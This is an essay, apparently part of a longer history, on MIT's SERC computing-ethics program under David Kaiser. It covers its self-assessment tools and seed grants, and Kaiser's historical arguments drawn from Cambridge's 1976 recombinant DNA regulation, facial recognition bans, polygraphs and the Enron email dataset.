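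For example, suppose a hospital removes the names from its records but keeps the clinic and date of each visit, and a company sells phone location data, also without names. If only one phone was at a certain clinic on both 3 March and 17 April, and only one patient record shows visits there on those two days, the phone and the record probably belong to the same person. The phone's location at night gives a home address, which may lead to a name. A reviewer who saw only one of the datasets might think it harmless. LEE faced a similar risk with badge records and health data, which may be why it controlled access even to data without names.

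The other tool was the Ethical Computing Platform, a free website where research groups would assess their own projects. Users would first imagine the futures their work might help create, then identify the values at stake, connect those values to particular design decisions and justify their choices. The process would produce an ethical impact report, and groups could repeat it as a project changed. Kaiser and Shah worked on the platform with Aude Oliva of the Quest for Intelligence, Ben Armstrong of MIT's IPC research center, and the philosophers Abby Everett Jaques and Milo Phillips-Brown.

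The method predates the platform. Jaques and Phillips-Brown had supplied the content for the decision-making protocol that Serena Booth taught in Software Studio. The protocol appears in the fall 2020 lecture slides *Ethics Protocol* (Booth, Phillips-Brown and Jaques, 2020). One exercise asked students to imagine they were engineers at a petition website and offered seven responses to a troubling assignment, ranging from doing it happily to resigning and leaking information to the public. Booth told Chalk Radio, MIT OpenCourseWare's podcast, that the process should help engineers find "value-laden decision points" in their work and make better choices by being more deliberate.

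A self-assessment like this suits an advisory role because researchers still make the decision. But the assessment depends on what they know and are willing to write down. A team that has never heard of reidentification may not list it as a possible outcome, while an outside reviewer might spot it immediately.

Kaiser's slides described the platform as "coming soon" and listed Cambridge's city government, professional organizations and companies among the partners for testing it. The platform does not seem to have launched publicly, and no after-incident report seems to have been published. The account of SERC in MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *Impact Report 2021–2022* (2023) is almost entirely about teaching and the scholars program and mentions neither tool.

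The protocol did last as teaching material. In MIT OpenCourseWare's *Ethical Protocol Assignment* (2025), students in a summer ethics course imagine that they designed a technology, then consider how people might use it and whom it would affect. The lecture also remains in SERC's open collection as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Ethics Protocol* (2026).

### Grants and symposia

After Kaiser and Shah left office, SERC's research work turned toward funding and public events. In 2023, SERC held its first symposium, on the opportunities and problems of the wide use of algorithms (Park, 2023, *Bringing the social and ethical responsibilities of computing to the forefront*).

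SERC awarded its first seed grants in July 2024, giving up to $100,000 to 16 of nearly 70 proposed projects (Park, 2024, *Inaugural SERC seed grants aim to advance ethical and responsible computing practices*). Susan Silbey, who had complained in 2019 about the College's "shorter leg", and a doctoral student received one for work on regulating the supply chains behind AI. Another supported a kidney transplant project co-led by Nikos Trichakis, then SERC's interim associate dean. A committee of 20 people from across MIT chose the winners, but the announcement does not mention whether Trichakis took part.

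Fifteen of the 16 projects were on the program of a symposium on 1 May 2025, according to the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *MIT Ethics of Computing Research Symposium 2025*. MIT's *Bringing meaning into technology deployment* (2025) describes results that some projects already had. Dimitris Bertsimas presented the kidney project's algorithm, which does in 14 seconds an analysis of transplant policy that usually takes six hours. Adam Berinsky and Gabrielle Péloquin-Skulski had tested labels on AI-generated social media posts. Labels that described how an image was made reduced belief in true posts as well as false ones, so a rule that simply required such labels could do some harm.

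Catherine D'Ignazio and the postdoctoral researcher Nikki Stevens had applied for money to develop a framework for involving communities in machine learning, one of the aims in the 2021 roadmap. They ended up gathering 25 researchers who wrote more than 20 position papers on AI.

The later rounds were smaller. SERC funded eight projects in June 2025 (Diehl, 2025, *Second round of SERC seed grants awarded to MIT scholars*). In August 2026 it chose another eight from more than 70 proposals, with awards of up to $92,000 (Diehl, 2026, *SERC awards third round of seed grants to MIT researchers*). Interest had held up, but an applicant's chance of success had fallen from roughly one in four to one in nine. One of the new projects, led by Chuchu Fan, will develop a way to audit AI systems that support important decisions before deployment. This resembles the review the 2021 group wanted, but it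 is research on how to audit and gives SERC no authority over other people's systems.

At the April 2026 symposium, Trichakis described SERC's mission as helping "ensure that ethical reflection and technical progress advance together", according to MIT News' *The crucial human component in computing and AI*. Neither that article nor the grant announcements mention any power to stop a project. The 2020 plan alone cannot show whether SERC has this power, because later procedures have replaced those it describes, according to a note on its first page, but there is no evidence that SERC ever gained it. SERC can decline to fund a project, but a researcher with other funding can continue without its approval.

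## What Kaiser said history and the humanities add to computing

SERC had no power over courses or research projects, so Kaiser had to convince engineers that history and the humanities could help them. He gave his longest public argument for this as associate dean on 18 November 2021, in a 31-minute talk that MIT Corporate Relations hosted (Kaiser, 2021). He had already made parts of the argument in two articles in MIT's *Spectrum* magazine in spring 2020 and in an MIT News interview in August 2021.

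Kaiser put forward the central idea before SERC existed, in "Blind Spots", a short piece he contributed to MIT News' *Ethics, computing, and AI* in March 2019, while MIT was still planning the College. He warned that researchers excited by a new project cannot overcome their own blind spots and momentum without help. He wanted MIT to hold continuing debates about the "whys" and "what ifs" of new technologies as well as the "hows", involving as many of the people concerned as possible.

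A year later he told Zimmerman that "our norms, rules, and laws haven't caught up" with the mass collection of seemingly innocent data or the use of AI to fake political videos. He also said that students needed to learn how different disciplines assess the same problem. He pointed to a new concentration in computing and society, with courses from nine departments including literature, and to a historian of finance who wanted to teach cryptocurrency with help from computing specialists.

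In the August 2021 interview with MIT News, Kaiser described the historical, philosophical, legal and cultural sides of computing as "essential for thinking critically" about current work. This wording was probably not his alone. Park had used almost the same sentence five months earlier, with "relevant" instead of "essential". Park had also credited Shah with a line about interpreting SERC's subject broadly, which Kaiser repeated in August.

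Both deans also thought that people affected by a technology should be heard. Shah made the point more directly, saying in 2020 that many of them "are not at the table" while engineers develop the technology. Kaiser had sought such people's views for the case studies, and he ended his November slides by calling for work with them and with those who put the technology into use.

Kaiser acknowledged the difficulty. He told O'Neill that humanists and engineers have "less immediate overlap in methods, approaches, or ways of framing questions", and he wondered what it would take to get them into a room together. His favorite example of people managing this came from Cambridge, MIT's home city.

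### The Cambridge debate over recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different sources. In the early 1970s biologists expected the technique to be very useful, but some feared that harmless bacteria might acquire cancer-causing genes and escape from a city laboratory. In 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford, David Baltimore of MIT and several colleagues called for a voluntary pause in some experiments. The next year a group made up almost entirely of life scientists met at Asilomar in California and recommended safety rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) drew on those rules in its June 1976 guidelines for the researchers it funded.

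Harvard was then planning a laboratory at the second-highest of four containment levels. Cambridge's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed fighting with Harvard, held a public hearing on 23 June, the day federal officials announced the guidelines. In the recording in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), he tells Harvard's delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", because most people in the room were laypeople who didn't know the scientists' abbreviations. The city council imposed a three-month moratorium on the research and later extended it, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*.

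The council also appointed a review board of Cambridge residents. Its seven members included a physician, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company, and a nun who worked as a nurse, and none had experience in biological research, as Cambridge Day reported on the debate's 50th anniversary. They met twice a week for about four months and heard scientists argue both sides. They recommended letting the research go ahead under rules stricter than NIH's. In February 1977, the council adopted an ordinance that banned experiments at the highest containment level and created a committee to oversee the rest.

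According to Zimmerman, Kaiser thought this process had laid the groundwork for the biotechnology industry in Kendall Square, next to MIT. He had known about the episode since at least 2010, when he edited *Becoming MIT*, which includes a chapter on it by John Durant. His fullest account is *We've Been Here Before*, a book chapter with the historian Marc Aidinoff, published in 2024 after Kaiser left SERC. They argue that the months of public debate built trust and produced clear rules under which university laboratories and then companies could thrive.

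Company records support part of this. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), a history by one of Kaiser's colleagues in MIT's Program in Science, Technology, and Society, describes two early firms that could have gone elsewhere. Biogen chose Cambridge in 1980. One of its executives admitted that the city's rules were stricter than those in other US cities, but Cambridge had already had its fight over the research, and he saw "uncertainty in surrounding communities".

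The Genetics Institute first tried Somerville, one of those communities, which had no rules on recombinant DNA. When 200 residents came to discuss the laboratory, the company's assurances did not persuade them. The company gave up on Somerville, met more opposition in Boston and settled in Cambridge in 1982. Banks later asked Cambridge's committee for proof that a biotechnology firm had passed the city's review.

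Scheffler also found that Cambridge accidentally repealed its own ordinance in 1978, and that by the following year the oversight committee had lost too many members to enforce anything. The repeal came to light when Biogen applied to open its laboratory. Biogen, the first company that would have to follow the new rules, then worked with the city on a version that covered commercial production. The council passed it in 1981 with only Vellucci opposed, and the industry grew under those rules.

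Cambridge had other attractions too. Biogen's scientific advisers cared most about being close to MIT and Harvard, and the city, which had lost much of its manufacturing, wanted the jobs and tax revenue. Biotechnology also grew quickly around San Francisco, where firms looked for towns with lenient rules, so strict local regulation can't have been necessary for a boom. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that once the public is worried, companies may prefer a settled, strict rule to a lenient one that could change.

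### Facial recognition in Cambridge and Somerville

Kaiser brought up recombinant DNA in 2020 because of a new local dispute. In an article that April, Zimmerman wrote that Cambridge and Somerville were considering bans on facial recognition software. "All-or-nothing solutions might not be the best way to go," Kaiser said, and he asked whether people from MIT and the two cities could meet to discuss the issue.

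By then both cities had voted for bans. Somerville's council voted 11–0 on 27 June 2019, according to the legal news site JD Supra, more than two months before Kaiser took office. Cambridge followed with a 9–0 vote on 13 January 2020, according to GBH's *Cambridge votes to ban face surveillance technology* (2020). A magazine's long production schedule might explain the mistake about Cambridge, but not the one about Somerville.

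The bans were also more limited than "all-or-nothing" suggests. Cambridge's ban stops city departments from using facial recognition or information obtained with it, but does not cover private companies. According to the Harvard Crimson's *Cambridge City Council Bans Facial Recognition*, a 2018 ordinance had let city officials use the technology if the council approved. Cambridge therefore had the kind of compromise Kaiser seemed to want before its councilors replaced it with a ban.

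Some of the bans' sponsors saw them as temporary. Grimes (2019), in *Facial recognition technology banned by city*, reported that Ben Ewen-Campen, who championed Somerville's ban, wanted it to last until society had "transparent democratic regulations" for the technology. In Cambridge, Marc McGovern argued for waiting until someone could prove that face surveillance was safe. Even Boston's police commissioner told a radio station that he didn't think the technology was ready, according to WBUR's *Somerville Bans Government Use Of Facial Recognition Tech* (2019).

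This is close to what Cambridge did in 1976, when it stopped the research before writing the rules. Aidinoff and Kaiser write that the review board worked "under threat of a complete ban", which must have given Harvard and MIT a strong reason to cooperate. Kaiser's precedent therefore supports a temporary ban at least as well as it supports his doubts about one. It also supports his suggestion of a meeting, because local reports of the facial recognition votes do not describe anything like the Cambridge board, which spent months questioning scientists. SERC does not seem to have organized such a meeting.

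The comparison is weakest on what a city can control. Harvard needed permission to build its laboratory, which would have used Cambridge's sewers. A software company can collect photographs of Cambridge residents from the internet without dealing with the city. Michael John Gorman, director of the MIT Museum, recommended the 1976 board as a model in a July 2026 op-ed, but he made a similar point about AI in general. In a passage reprinted in MIT STS Program's *Michael John Gorman Publishes Op-Ed in the Observer* (2026), he wrote that recombinant DNA was "a contained problem in a handful of laboratories", while AI is already in clinics, courts and classrooms.

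The risks also differ. The dangers people debated in 1976 were hypothetical, and Cambridge Day reports no known public health crisis from recombinant DNA since then. By Kaiser's 2021 talk, facial recognition had already contributed to wrongful arrests.

### Fingerprints, lie detectors and face matches

In that talk Kaiser compared facial recognition with fingerprinting. According to his slides, fingerprinting was "far from perfect" but subject to expert review, training and standards, while thousands of US police forces could buy facial recognition programs with no regulation at all. The claim about regulation was too sweeping, since Cambridge, Somerville and Boston had all passed bans by then, but it fairly described places without such laws.

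A purely technical account of the problem begins with error rates. In the 2019 federal tests that Kaiser cited, error rates differed greatly between people from different parts of the world, and false matches were two to five times as common for women as for men. The tests covered two tasks. In one-to-one matching, a program checks whether someone is who they claim to be. In one-to-many matching, it searches a collection of photographs, as police do when they have a picture of an unknown suspect.

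Small error rates add up in a large search. Suppose a program wrongly matches two people once in ten million comparisons for one group and once in 100,000 for another. Police search a million photographs of people from the suspect's own group, and the suspect is not among them. On average, the search will produce 0.1 false matches if the suspect is from the first group and ten if from the second. Whether any of those ten people is arrested depends on what the officers do next, such as looking for a witness or other evidence, which no test of the software can measure.

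The history of fingerprinting is largely about this second stage. In 2004 a mistaken fingerprint match put an Oregon lawyer in jail over the Madrid commuter train bombings. Decades of standards had not prevented the error, but several expert panels then reexamined the science behind fingerprinting, and the profession updated its procedures and training. A police force that uses facial recognition without an agreed procedure has no comparable standards to revise after a wrongful arrest.

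By 2024 Kaiser had added a less reassuring comparison with the polygraph, or lie detector. In 1922 a US judge refused to admit a polygraph result in the murder trial of James Frye. The case led to a rule that courts should accept only scientific methods that scientists generally accept. The rule did little to limit the polygraph's use outside court. In 1983 a federal study found only limited evidence that polygraph tests worked, and estimated that US employers outside the federal government were still giving more than a million a year. Aidinoff and Kaiser think facial recognition has spread in a similar way, to schools, entertainment venues and hiring, while experts were still documenting its flaws.

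The polygraph is the best example of what Kaiser's history adds to an account of bias. It shows that a technology can spread for reasons that have little to do with accuracy (one police chief liked it because it made his force look scientific) and that a strict rule in one place may not limit its use in another. An engineer may reasonably hope to fix bias by making a program equally accurate for everyone, but that may not be enough.

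Facial recognition does identify people, however, and developers can improve it, whereas it is doubtful that a polygraph can detect lies at all. The federal figures cover programs submitted in 2019 and are a poor guide to those on sale in 2026, yet Aidinoff and Kaiser relied on them in 2024. As the programs become more accurate, facial recognition becomes more like fingerprinting, and the argument depends more on training and standards.

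### Where the Enron emails came from

Kaiser's other extended example in 2021 was the collection of Enron emails that researchers use to train language programs. He went beyond the technical point that the emails are an unrepresentative sample and explained how the collection came to exist. More than 20 Enron executives pleaded guilty or were convicted after the company's collapse, and the federal energy regulator put the emails on a public website after very little processing. Kaiser reminded his audience that Mark Zuckerberg was still an undergraduate when the emails were released in 2003, so few people had reason to imagine what others might later do with so much personal writing.

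He quoted the legal scholar Amanda Levendowski, who called the emails "biased, low-friction data". Low-friction data are easy to get and carry little legal risk, which helps explain why researchers kept using a source they knew was flawed. Levendowski noted that some had used the emails to study gender bias and power within the company, while others continued to train programs on them.

The origin of the data affects how its problems can be fixed. A statistician might give some messages more weight than others, but that can't add the views of people who never worked at Enron or obtain the consent of those who did. If developers use the emails mainly because they are free and legally safe, someone has to make better data just as easy to use.

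However, knowing where data came from does not show how much harm they did. Kaiser's slides include no test comparing a program trained on Enron emails with one trained on other data, and the effect probably depends on the task. Enron's corporate culture might have little effect on a program that sorts messages by topic, but it could badly skew one that judges whether an employee sounds like a leader. The example is also dated, because large language models now learn from so much text that one company's emails can make up only a tiny part of it.

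### Doubts about this use of history

One objection is that a historian can find a precedent for almost anything. Kaiser's conclusion has been consistent. He and Jonathan Moreno gave *Dual-use research* (2012) the subtitle "Self-censorship is not enough", writing after virologists had paused some research on dangerous flu viruses. Twelve years later, Aidinoff and Kaiser drew nearly the same lesson for AI from nuclear weapons, recombinant DNA and forensic science. They did not look for cases in which scientists had regulated themselves successfully, so the agreement among their three examples is weaker evidence than it might seem.

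They reply that nobody should rely on a single analogy. They criticize commentators who think only of Asilomar or the Manhattan Project, the US effort to build the atomic bomb, and say that the differences between a past case and AI can also be useful. This is more careful than Kaiser's brief comparison in 2020, and their examples do support different conclusions. Cambridge is an argument for more public control, while the nuclear case is partly a warning about too much government control. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission. Soviet physicists noticed that the papers had stopped appearing, concluded that a weapon was possible and pressed their government harder to act. After the war, US officials used nuclear secrecy to silence critics.

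Aidinoff and Kaiser end with three principles: researchers' self-policing is not enough, oversight must include people outside research, and reviews must recur as a technology changes. But Scheffler found that in Cambridge, Biogen accepted inspections and fees but fought having to renew its permit every year, because it was about to spend millions of dollars on the site. The city settled for an annual inspection. Some of the stability that made Cambridge attractive came from limiting the kind of recurring public review that Kaiser recommends.

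The principle about self-policing is also awkward for SERC. The website that Kaiser and Shah had planned would have asked researchers to assess their own projects, which would not have been enough by Kaiser's later standard. The outside review and after-incident investigations that their action group proposed in 2021 came closer to meeting that standard, though most of the people involved would have been from MIT.

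Another objection is that humanists in a computing college may end up serving the engineers' agenda. The Cambridge story is easy to use this way because it implies that public debate is good for business. In GBH's *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026), one participant in the 1976 hearing said that the rules had improved safety and "certainly they didn't stop our colleagues from becoming millionaires and billionaires". But if the value of public debate depends on the industry that follows, it is hard to defend a debate that ends in a refusal. Aidinoff and Kaiser acknowledge in a note that the boom's benefits were unequal, but their main text dwells on its success.

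Several of Kaiser's MIT colleagues had raised a related worry in the 2019 series that included "Blind Spots". Susan Silbey warned against teaching ethics as a string of anecdotes about bad choices. The philosophers Caspar Hare, later Kaiser's successor, and Kieran Setiya wrote that talking only about ethics makes problems look solvable by individuals, when many need "systemic change". The media scholar T.L. Taylor argued that ethical students will make no progress in workplaces that give them no way to push back.

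They were not writing about Kaiser, but his examples partly answer them. The wrongful arrests in his slides involved police procedures as well as software, and he concluded more generally that new technologies enter "existing institutional frameworks". His history is mostly about courts, regulators and city councils, and has few heroes or villains. It does less to address Taylor's concern, because a student who learned from Kaiser how Cambridge regulated DNA research would understand why outside oversight matters but would still need an employer willing to listen.
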